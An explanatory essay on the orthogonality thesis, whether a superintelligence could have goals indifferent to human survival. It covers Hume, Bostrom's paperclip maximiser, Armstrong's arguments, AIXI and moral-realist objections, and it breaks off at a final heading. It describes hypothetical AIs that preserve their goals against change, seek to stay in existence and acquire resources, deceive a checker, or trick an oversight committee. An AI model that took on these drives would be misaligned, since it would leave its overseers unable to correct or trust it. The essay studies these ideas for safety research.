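# The orthogonality thesis: could a superintelligence have goals that are incomprehensible or indifferent to human survival?

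## Intelligence, goals and what "orthogonal" means

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine what it ultimately wants. An agent is anything that acts to bring about outcomes, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which is that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph. Each point on the graph is a possible agent, and moving along one axis does not require moving along the other. The picture is loose, because goals have no natural order.

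The thesis matters for AI because it implies that making a system more intelligent need not make it benevolent, so developers have to consider its goals separately. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) infers from this that successfully training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular.

### The basic terms

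Intelligence has a narrow meaning in this debate. Bostrom uses the word for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental rationality, which doesn't include good judgement about what is worth wanting. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man may still plan flawlessly around his preference, which is enough to make him intelligent in this sense.

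Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a mind far superior to the most gifted humans at almost everything, from scientific creativity to social skills and "general wisdom". The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, since it was good at only one thing. But if wisdom includes caring about the right things, a superintelligence indifferent to people is a contradiction in terms, and the definition rules it out without any evidence about actual machines. It is more useful to define a superintelligence as a system far better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task, and to leave its goals open. Bostrom prefers this thinner concept because a system that fails a philosopher's test for wisdom or full rationality could still be extremely powerful.

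A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because doing so helps with a final goal. Most people file tax returns, for example, to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, give another example in *Orthogonality*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website. One neighbour learns carpentry because she needs a table, and another because he enjoys it. Their behaviour might look the same until a nearby shop started selling cheap tables. She would then have a reason to stop, but he would not. A machine's helpful behaviour is likewise compatible with a final goal of helping, and also with some other goal that helping happens to serve.

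A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. In expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets it out, the rule assigns a number to each consequence, a second function assigns a probability to each event, and the value of an act is the average of the scores, weighted by those probabilities:

expected utility of an act = sum, over all its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × score of the outcome)

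The stock example in this literature is an agent that scores outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. Suppose plan A has a 60 per cent chance of producing 100 paperclips and otherwise produces none, while plan B produces 50 for certain. The agent chooses A because its expected utility is 60. Expected utility theory constrains how an agent pursues its preferences, not which preferences it has, so it does not rule out paperclips as a goal. An online reference entry, *utility function*, cautions that an agent can behave as if it had a utility function without representing one internally, and that the formalism is unrelated to utilitarianism, the moral philosophy with the similar name.

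### Three readings of the thesis

Writers attach the name "orthogonality thesis" to three claims of very different strength, and critics complain that its defenders slide between them.

Bostrom stated the possibility version of the thesis, which holds that almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal could exist. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The claim covers all possible designs, so a single suitable design is enough to make a pairing possible. It would still hold if some particular method of building AI turned out always to yield kindly systems. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry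 that sets out Yudkowsky's view, uses the thesis as a premise for two conclusions. The first is that people can build a nice AI, and the second is that they can fail in the attempt, in which case the AI will not become nice on its own.

Yudkowsky's strong version adds that an intelligent agent can pursue a strange goal with no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Suppose aliens offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip it made. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. On the strong version, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as those people, and its design need not be twisted or inefficient or have blind spots. An impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, is impossible whether an agent is paid to achieve it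 or simply wants it. The strong version would be false if a paperclip agent had to be somewhat less intelligent in order not to notice that paperclips are pointless. Someone could also accept the possibility version and reject the strong one, because they think agents with strange goals can exist, though only with awkward, inefficient designs.

The independence claim is that, among the AIs people actually build, intelligence tells us almost nothing about goals. If a laboratory announced a model far more capable than its last, we would have no clue whether the new model cared about people more than the old one did, or less, or about something else altogether. This is a claim about frequencies, so it can't be established by describing conceivable agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes something close to it. The paper dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic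 because the scenario assumes an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas what a living thing learns depends on what it needs in order to survive. This is a strong objection to independence, at least for evolved creatures, but not to the possibility version, which doesn't require any familiar process to produce the strange agent. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on independence here. The If Anyone Builds It page grants that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and treats the question of which ones as separate from orthogonality.

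In handwriting, the equivalent of the possibility version is true and the equivalent of the independence claim is false. A person can write fluently in mirror image. Leonardo da Vinci filled thousands of notebook pages that way. The psychologists McIntosh and Della Sala, who describe his case in *Mirror-writing* (2012), have also studied Kasimir Bordihn, a German artist who has practised it for more than fifty years. Skilled writing is therefore possible in either direction, but reversal is rare among adults who learned to write in ordinary schools. In one test of 86 healthy people, 7 per cent made some reversal when they wrote with the left hand, and nobody did with the right. Shinohara, Yokoi and colleagues (2022), in *Mirror writing and cortical hypometabolism in Parkinson's disease*, found no reversals with either hand among 23 healthy Japanese adults. These tests counted slips rather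 than settled habits, and nearly all such slips involve single letters rather than whole words.

So someone who knows only that a stranger went to an English school and writes fluently can predict with near certainty which direction the stranger writes in. Skill is evidence of direction because the same lessons produced both. Mirror-writing is very common while children are learning, and they grow out of it as they master the script. Intelligence does not explain the change, since the research that McIntosh and Della Sala review found no difference in intelligence between children who mirror-write and others of the same age. The comparison with school makes only a logical point. Whether the training that makes an AI system capable also gives it goals that people would recognise is an empirical question.

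### Indifference, hostility and shared means

An agent is indifferent to human survival if it gives it no weight as a final goal. A paperclip agent's utility function, for example, depends only on the number of paperclips. A hostile agent's utility function would give people a negative weight, so outcomes with fewer people would score higher. An indifferent goal is not necessarily incomprehensible, since anyone can understand wanting paperclips.

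An indifferent agent may treat people well or badly, depending on what serves its goal. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. If its makers arranged for promoting human welfare to be its best way to get more decimals, it would promote human welfare. If its situation changed so that it expected more decimals from a world without people, its behaviour would change at once. Yudkowsky wrote that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you" in a list of claims to which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied. Caplan, who was arguing the other side, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

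Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. Bostrom names five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

### Alignment and the making of a language model

Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals, or the behavior, that its makers intend. An AI can have one without the other, as the pi calculator shows, and much of the later dispute is about which one a given method secures. The orthogonality thesis does not imply that either is easy to achieve. Bostrom warned in a footnote that even builders who knew how to make a superintelligence might find it hard to give it a goal of their choosing.

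In 2003 he had written as though designers would choose an AI's "top-level goal" and put it in place, but developers shape today's leading systems less directly, through training. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of numerical connections, that produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of making such systems. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the strength of its connections to reduce its mistakes. For a language model, the examples are mostly text that people wrote, and the task is to predict how the text continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the base model on a smaller set of examples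 that show the kind of output they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score. Some scores reflect human feedback, which moves the model towards answers that people prefer. Others come from checking the result, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct or a program works, which moves the model towards whatever passes the check. Developers alternate between these techniques and testing until the model meets their specifications.

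No one writes a final goal into the network at any stage. Whatever goals a model has, if "goals" is the right word, come from training, so it matters which stage shapes them most. If pretraining does, there is some reason to expect motives like those of the people who wrote the text. If reinforcement learning does, the motives may follow whatever the scores happened to favour, and a check on whether a program runs doesn't measure human welfare. The balance between the stages has also been shifting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computing power when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

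People often treat three separate questions about superintelligence as one. Is a superintelligence indifferent to human survival possible? Is one likely, given how people actually build AI? If one were on the way, could alignment still work on it?

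## 1739 to 2016: the case that any goal can go with any intelligence

### Hume on reason and desire

The case for the orthogonality thesis begins with the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He also thought that reason could not oppose the passions, by which he meant desires and emotions of every kind, although moralists had long praised people who let reason overrule their passions.

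Hume divided reasoning into two sorts. The first concerns relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without some such purpose the total would not matter to him. The second concerns cause and effect, and it moves people only if they already care about the cause or the effect. Someone who learns that a road leads to Perth has no reason to take it unless he wants something there. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" because it can show people how to get what they want but cannot move them to act without a desire.

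He also argued that a desire can't be true or false. Thirst and anger, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world, so they can't misrepresent it. Hume allowed that a desire can be called unreasonable in two cases. A man may want a fruit because he wrongly thinks it is delicious, or he may choose a means that won't get him what he wants. In both cases the mistake lies in his judgement, and correcting it changes what he does. If he makes no such mistake, his preference isn't contrary to reason, even if he would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

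Hume thought this sounds wrong because some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. If he was right, the same mistake may lead people to expect a very clever machine to be kind. The people we call reasonable usually have both good judgement and calm goodwill, and we don't notice that the two are separate.

Philosophers still dispute Hume's account. Bostrom drew support from it in 2012 but did not make the orthogonality thesis depend on it. He argued that even if some beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have a desire strong enough to override them. He also thought the thesis could be true even if moral facts exist.

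### Paperclips and the space of possible minds

The paperclip maximiser appears in Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He wrote that a superintelligence might have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he described how well-meaning programmers might create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He said such a mind seemed perfectly possible but didn't argue for this at length. He wanted to stop readers from assuming that a superintelligence would have humanlike motives, good or bad. The same passage describes a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to free itself.

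Yudkowsky offered a general reason to take such minds seriously. All humans have the same kind of brain, so human minds form a small cluster in a very large space of possible minds, and the term "AI" covers nearly everything outside it. His essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (25 June 2008, according to MinibearRex's LessWrong rerun) compares the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Bostrom made the same point with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us but had nearly identical brains and are close together in the space of all minds.

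Bostrom also borrowed an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, and forgot that a giant insect might not find her attractive. An alien would at least have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its young, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

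Arbital argues that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, a number with 301,030 digits. If even one of them describes a mind that wants only paperclips, the claim that no possible mind does is false.

This is weak as it stands, because it works for almost any property. Presumably one of those descriptions is of a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. A sceptic can grant that such a mind is possible but expect it to be feeble, since the error would ruin its engineering, and then say the same of a mind that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky accepts the point in the Arbital entry. He writes that, to a sceptic, the size of the space supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis, in which the strange minds exist but may be no good at anything. To defend a stronger version, he needs a relevant difference between an odd goal and a false belief.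 Hume's argument suggests one, that only the false belief conflicts with the world.

### Bostrom's statement and Armstrong's defence

In 2012 Bostrom described intelligence and goals as "orthogonal axes" along which agents "can freely vary". His plainer version includes the words "more or less", which leave room for exceptions. He allowed that an agent might have too little memory for a complex goal, or might have an urgent desire to be stupid. He also allowed that an agent may only count as having a goal if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. For example, a thermostat with a treatise on human happiness stored in its memory doesn't want people to be happy. None of these exceptions implies that a highly intelligent machine would lose interest in paperclips.

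Bostrom noted in a footnote that a logically possible pairing of intelligence and goal may be hard to build. This applies to machines that want paperclips as much as to machines that care about people. In the main text, however, he said that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. Orthogonality doesn't imply this. The claim is plausible if programmers write the goal as code, because a rule for counting is much shorter than a description of human values. It is less obviously true of trained neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the If Anyone Builds It page that the preferences training instils most easily are complex, weird and unintended.

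Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended it much more fully in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong began by admitting that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wanted to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, for example, couldn't both succeed and stay intelligent. Another agent's goal might be so complicated that writing it down would take five planets' worth of material, or that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what the goal was. Armstrong therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, but he kept impossible goals. An agent can set out to disprove a basic law of logic, and it will soon realise that it has to show that classical logic is inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally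 tried to do.

With those exclusions, his thesis was that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He did not claim that an agent could move freely from one goal to another, or keep its goal while its intelligence grew. For the AIs that people might actually build, he defended the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's possible goals. He said his arguments made this more likely but did not prove it.

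His first example was AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI receives observations and a reward, which is just a number, from an environment whose rules it doesn't know. It considers every set of rules that a computer program could express. At the start, it gives each set a probability that falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program for it, so a set that needs ten more bits begins with about a thousandth of the probability. As observations come in, it becomes more confident in the rules that predicted them. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the rules still in play. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the measure of intelligence that goes with this agent:

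intelligence of an agent = sum, over all computable environments, of (weight of the environment × total reward the agent can expect there)

Simpler environments count more toward the score. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score. Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, so no computer could run AIXI, and the approximations researchers have devised are still impractical.

AIXI's procedure is the same whatever the reward is for. An engineer could connect the reward to a paperclip counter or to a measure of children's health, and AIXI would pursue either with the same skill. Armstrong concluded that the thesis seems true in this extreme theoretical case.

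But AIXI maximises the reward, not the paperclips. It would interfere with the counter if that produced a higher number than making paperclips did. Armstrong set aside the difficulties of measuring a goal. Yudkowsky grants in the Arbital entry that AIXI-tl, a computable variant, can care only about its sensory data, and that making it care about creating enormous diamonds in the outside world would be hard. AIXI therefore shows that the greatest possible intelligence can go with any reward signal, not that it can go with any goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly closes this gap by extending AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function, though the agent still deals with the world only through its actions and what it perceives.

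AIXI couldn't exist in our universe, so Armstrong needed a route from it to an agent that could. He imagined a being with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G. The being designs a machine that could run in the real world and would achieve G as effectively as possible. If the design succeeds, the machine is an intelligent agent with goal G. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because the argument needs only the machine to be possible. Someone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that for some goal G:

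1. No efficient agent with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A designer who wanted G, and had unlimited intelligence, time and resources, would fail to make one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to make one would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself would be unable to.
5. Any alien society would fail in the same ways.
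6. No course of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong acknowledged that the later claims all follow from the first and serve to show how strong it is. The thought experiment is less decisive than the length of the list makes it seem, because a sceptic can expect either of two results. If agents that wanted G really were clumsy, the designer would either find that its best design was clumsy or build a machine that wanted something else and arrange for it to serve G.

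The fourth claim is hardest to believe when G is making paperclips, since a rich society could make a great many. But its members would be making them for a reward or to avoid punishment. This would show that intelligence can be used to pursue the goal, but not that an intelligent agent could have it as a final goal.

### Paid and unpaid paperclip makers

Yudkowsky's argument for the strong version of the thesis tries to close that gap. It starts from the aliens who pay people for every paperclip. According to the Arbital entry, people would have to answer two questions to earn the money: how many paperclips would a given policy produce, and which policy would produce many? Both questions are factual, so the correct answers don't depend on who asks or why. A different mind could therefore do the same calculations and carry out the best policy without being paid, because its actions follow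 from those calculations. It could also know that paperclips are dull, since neither answer depends on whether they are.

One objection is that such a mind would be a poor scientist. People study electricity out of curiosity and find uses for it later, while a mind that cared only about paperclips would study only paperclips. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who raises this objection has just thought of a better way to make paperclips, and that an equally capable planner would think of it too and study electricity for the sake of paperclips, as instrumental convergence predicts. This reply works best for an agent that can foresee which research will be useful. Curiosity helps people partly because they can't foresee this. A more limited paperclip agent would therefore need a substitute for curiosity, such as a policy of exploring widely, and nothing obvious prevents it from adopting one.

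Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 on the If Anyone Builds It page, using the example of making tiny titanium cubes. Someone who has to sell cubes to feed a family, they write, doesn't stop making them because cubes are boring. They argue that for every mind that could work out how to make cubes for a large enough payment, there is another possible mind whose actions are driven directly by the same calculations. That mind might get full marks in an ethics exam and still make cubes. Their 2025 wording, that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it for some further reason, is softer than the Arbital entry's claim that it adds no difficulty at all.

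### One planner, three scoring rules

A small example illustrates the argument. A planner is choosing between three plans for a town. Plan A keeps the town as it is, with one small paperclip works. Plan B turns the houses and farms into factories. Plan C builds a large factory on the edge of town. For each plan, the planner predicts the number of paperclips and the inhabitants' welfare on a scale from 0 to 100. The planner then combines these predictions into a single score using a scoring rule, and picks the plan with the highest score. The mixed rule in the last column is welfare plus one point for every hundred paperclips.

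| Plan | Predicted paperclips | Predicted welfare | Score: paperclips only | Score: welfare only | Score: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | **80** | 90 |
| B | 9,000 | 10 | **9,000** | 10 | 100 |
| C | 5,000 | 60 | 5,000 | 60 | **110** |

The planner makes the same predictions each time, but it chooses B under the first rule, A under the second and C under the third. Under the paperclip rule, it still correctly predicts that plan B would be terrible for the inhabitants, but this doesn't affect the score.

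In the sense used here, a more intelligent planner makes more accurate predictions. If a less intelligent planner following the paperclip rule wrongly expects plan C to yield 12,000 paperclips, it chooses C and gets 5,000 when it could have had 9,000. If it follows the welfare rule and wrongly expects plan B to raise welfare to 95, it chooses B and ruins the town. Better predictions help a planner achieve either goal, but they don't change which goal it has.

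The example also shows how an odd goal differs from a false belief. A planner that thought 2 + 2 = 5 would miscount wire, workers and paperclips, so it would make wrong predictions and do badly under any of the scoring rules. Changing the scoring rule doesn't change the predictions. Yudkowsky gives a similar reply in the Arbital entry, where he writes that nothing among the quarks ranks one outcome above another, so a designer can vary how a mind ranks actions without affecting how it predicts quarks.

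### Why an agent would protect its goals

A paperclip agent might still be unstable if it tended to revise its goal as it learned more. Yudkowsky says the thesis would be wrong if a paperclip agent had special trouble continuing to want paperclips, or building successors that wanted them, while agents that were nice to all sapient life had no such trouble.

*Preference stability*, a short LessWrong entry, gives the usual answer through a story about a pill. Gandhi doesn't want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects that he would then commit murders, which he now opposes. A paperclip agent would likewise refuse a pill that made it care about human welfare, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Bostrom had used the same reasoning in 2003 to offer reassurance. A friend who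 tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you was never your friend, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly.

The worked example shows why. If the paperclip agent switched to the welfare rule, it would later choose plan A and make 1,000 paperclips instead of 9,000. That is worse by its current rule, so it doesn't switch. A welfare agent would refuse the paperclip rule for the same reason, since it would later choose plan B and welfare would be 10 instead of 80. This holds for any pair of rules. The agent chooses from the same plans under either rule, and it already picks the plan that its current rule scores highest, so switching can never lead to a plan that the current rule scores higher.

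The proof fails if switching changes which plans are available. Suppose a trading partner deals only with agents whose concern for welfare it can verify, and offers 12,000 paperclips to any agent that adopts the welfare rule. Switching now yields 13,000 paperclips, so the paperclip agent switches. Bostrom listed this kind of case in 2012 as social signalling, along with other exceptions. Other people may have preferences about what the agent wants, and the agent may have reason to satisfy them. The agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its goal may take up so much storage, and be so unlikely ever to matter, that the agent is better off without it.

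The argument also assumes an agent that knows what it wants and what a change would do. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people often have no clear top goal, so the reasoning need not apply to them. He limited it to a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure, and thought the argument was a good reason to build one that way. Language model developers have since taken a different approach. According to the entry on *preference stability*, a less advanced agent might want to keep its goals but be unable to tell which changes to itself would preserve them.

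Researchers have tried to describe agents that keep their goals while reasoning about and rebuilding themselves. According to Arbital, the best design as of early 2017 needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements the agent considered. At that rate, increasing the size from five units to six raises the number of steps from about four billion to about 18 billion billion. These designs all leave the choice of utility function open, which supports the thesis in theory, but they don't show that a practical machine could keep whatever goal it was given.

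Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted this last step. According to the Arbital entry, he thought that only some goals might be stable in powerful, realistic AIs, perhaps only goals about the agent's own sense data, because those might be the only ones that retraining could adequately supervise. He gave this a significant probability, though he didn't think it the most likely outcome. Under the entry, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how efficient a paperclip maximiser would have to be for the thesis to count as true. Yudkowsky proposed 95 per cent of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought the thesis very likely if the bar were 50 per cent, but even then he considered 99 per cent confidence much too high. His doubts don't support the hope that intelligence brings kindness, because he thought that if some goals were unavailable,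 human values were much more likely to be among them than maximising paperclips.

### When planner and goal don't come apart

The payment argument and the worked example both treat an agent as having one part that predicts and another that scores. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces this separation to classical decision theory, which assumes it by using one set of variables for what an agent knows and an independent set for what it prefers. This is a fair description of the worked example, where the planner's scoring rule is easy to swap because the design makes it a separate part.

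Armstrong wrote that the thesis is trivially true if programmers give an AI its utility function as a separate component, because they can replace the component. But he noted that many designs don't necessarily have this separation, including neural networks, genetic algorithms (programs that improve by mutation and selection) and human beings. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so this is now the case that matters most.

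In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone does not determine a unique split between a planning method and a set of preferences. If an observer sees an agent choose plan B from the table, the agent might be a good planner that wants paperclips, or a good planner that wants people to suffer, since B has the lowest welfare. Or it might want people to do well but plan so badly that it always picks the worst option. Further choices could rule out the paperclip explanation, but the other two agents would always make the same choices. They also proved that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem, and acting on the wrong one can do great harm. Observers need assumptions about what counts as rational, which they can't get from observation. The proof concerns what an observer can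 infer, so it doesn't rule out agents whose goals really are separate from their planning. It does mean that nobody can find a network's scoring rule just by watching what the network does.

Armstrong's first reply for agents without a separate utility function was to point to people. Human brains have no such function, yet people have become firefighters, saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. An exact digital copy of a brain would have that person's goals, so if such copies could be made, an AI could have any goal that any human has ever had. Training could then push those goals further, for instance by rewarding a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. This is good evidence that minds can want very different things even if their values are mixed up with their thinking. It doesn't show that a mind could care only about paperclips, because no human ever has. For that, Armstrong suggested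 taking a charity worker devoted to saving distant lives and replacing the lives with paperclips. He called this more speculative. It is also circular, because changing one goal while leaving the rest of the mind intact is possible only if the goal is separable.

His second reply avoids that problem by leaving the mind as it is. A person with a gun to his head will do almost anything the gunman orders, and is no less intelligent for it. Armstrong proposed combining the two roles in one AI. A simple component checks whether goal G is being met and punishes or erases the rest of the system if it isn't. The rest can be a neural network or anything else, as long as it cares most about its own survival or something similar that the checker controls. The combined system then works towards any goal that the checker can measure. It is debatable whether G is its final goal, since the intelligent part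 still cares most about survival and would have a strong reason to deceive the checker if it could.

Armstrong also suggested other ways to make AIs of roughly human ability with unusual goals. Builders could introduce random errors, which would change an AI's goals but probably also damage its intelligence. They could then use artificial evolution to restore that intelligence, though this might undo some of the change in goals. They could make an agent that wanted only to frustrate another agent's plans, as vengeful people sometimes do. They could also combine several agents into one, with a way to negotiate a joint goal. With all these methods, he thought it nearly certain that builders could produce a human-level AI with any goal that humans can comprehend. He didn't claim that the methods would produce every possible goal.

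The thesis is harder to defend for superintelligence, which would have to come out of some process such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might favour certain goals. Armstrong distinguished two ways this could make the thesis false. Under "convergence", every superintelligence that people design ends up with one of a few goals. Under "incompleteness", there are large classes of goals that no superintelligence could have. He thought convergence very unlikely, because it would have to happen even when designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it, including designers with immoral goals who didn't want their machine to care about morality. He added that if designers often miss the goal they aim at, the range of goals will probably be wider. He admitted that these arguments are weaker against incompleteness, since some goals might be possible in theory but out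 of reach in practice.

Armstrong's best argument for superintelligence uses an Oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The smaller system asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then takes the one that does most for G. Together they act as a superintelligence with goal G. As in the worked example, there are predictions and a scoring rule. The Oracle supplies the first and the smaller system the second, so the two parts are separate even if the Oracle is a neural network. A sceptic would have to argue that nobody could build an Oracle. Armstrong found that hard to believe, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be strange if only machines with certain goals could have that skill. It would be less strange if machines acquired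 knowledge as living things do, by learning what serves their needs. An Oracle might then have aims of its own and distort its answers to suit them. But the possibility version of the thesis requires only that one accurate Oracle be possible.

Armstrong also considered having a large committee of human-level AIs, all devoted to G, check everything a superintelligence did. He conceded that this would work only up to a point, because a sufficiently superhuman system could trick or seduce any committee.

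He expected the first advanced AIs to come from particular teams using particular methods, perhaps including training through interaction with people. With those methods, the teams would probably aim for a narrow range of goals. He thought the thesis was mainly a warning to them to work carefully to instil the goals they wanted.

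## 2010 to 2026: would a superintelligence reason its way to morality?

The arguments for the thesis depend on the idea that reasoning helps an agent pursue its goals without changing them. Critics doubt this. Some think a superintelligence would discover moral facts and act on them, or would come to care about people while working out what its own goal meant. Others leave morality aside and argue that competition would eliminate agents with pointless goals.

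### Moral facts and the motive to act on them

Immanuel Kant, writing a generation after Hume, rejected his view that reason cannot supply final goals. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and if more intelligent machines are also more rational, then machines that designed ever more intelligent successors would also be designing ever more moral ones. The later machines might have better values than their makers, but by 2010 philosophers had noticed a drawback for anyone trying to build a safe AI. A machine that could reject its predecessors' values as irrational would also be harder to hold to any values its makers chose.

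This argument works only if "rational" means the same thing throughout. Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, in which case a machine could be superb at science and strategy without being rational in that sense. Even if intelligence does influence values, it might not push them towards morality.

A more direct argument starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A superintelligence would know calculus and that there are no married bachelors. It couldn't learn these things by observation alone, so it would need a general ability to reason about abstract matters. If it is also a fact that suffering is bad and that paperclips aren't worth making for their own sake, the same ability should discover that too. On this view, our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little, because we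 can also imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do that.

The two cases differ, though, because rejecting evolution leads to wrong predictions and wanting paperclips need not. Reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of moral opinions, but several sets may be consistent, and the one a thinker reaches may depend on the opinions they started with. Realists can answer that good reasoning does more than remove contradictions, and that people sometimes come to see that something matters. They then have to explain why every sufficiently intelligent machine would be able to see it. Bostrom allowed in 2012 that fully understanding moral facts might require a separate faculty, and that a machine could plan flawlessly without it.

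Even a machine that knew the moral facts might not act on them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) sets out three conditions for moral facts to change a superintelligence's goals: the facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them makes it act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gave each claim a 60 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true would give the combination about 22 per cent.

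Häggström's example is a superintelligent AI that wants only to win at the board game Go. It works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. Both conclusions may be correct, but neither gives the AI a reason to stop, because it doesn't care about the commandments or about pleasure. The cube-making mind on the If Anyone Builds It page can likewise pass an ethics exam without being motivated by its answers. The same page describes aliens who want a prime number of stones in their nests. They aren't making a factual mistake, so greater intelligence would not correct them.

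Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies to the realists that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require a superintelligence to be ignorant of morality. He also argues that people who rely on moral internalism misunderstand what it implies. Internalism holds, roughly, that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is moved to do it, at least a little, but a stronger desire for something else may outweigh that motivation. And if a judgement counts as sincere only when it moves the person who makes it, an AI that remains unmoved hasn't made a moral judgement, however accurately it can list which acts are right. Internalism would then change how we describe the AI's state of mind without changing what the AI does.

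Human beings provide only weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would reason its way to morality. Some very intelligent people have cared little about anyone else, which counts against a tight link between intelligence and goodness. Defenders of the link reply that people often lack the will to do what they think best, and that even the cleverest fall far short of a superintelligence. They add that intelligent people who care little about others nearly always care about their own suffering, and so aren't indifferent to everything that matters.

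An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) points out that Kant's argument applies at most to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine without these could still be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a human belief or desire.

A superintelligence that did follow the moral facts might still wipe out humanity. Suppose the correct morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Häggström notes that a superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn all available matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near that efficient, so it would kill us all. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a compromise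 in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, becomes hedonium.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

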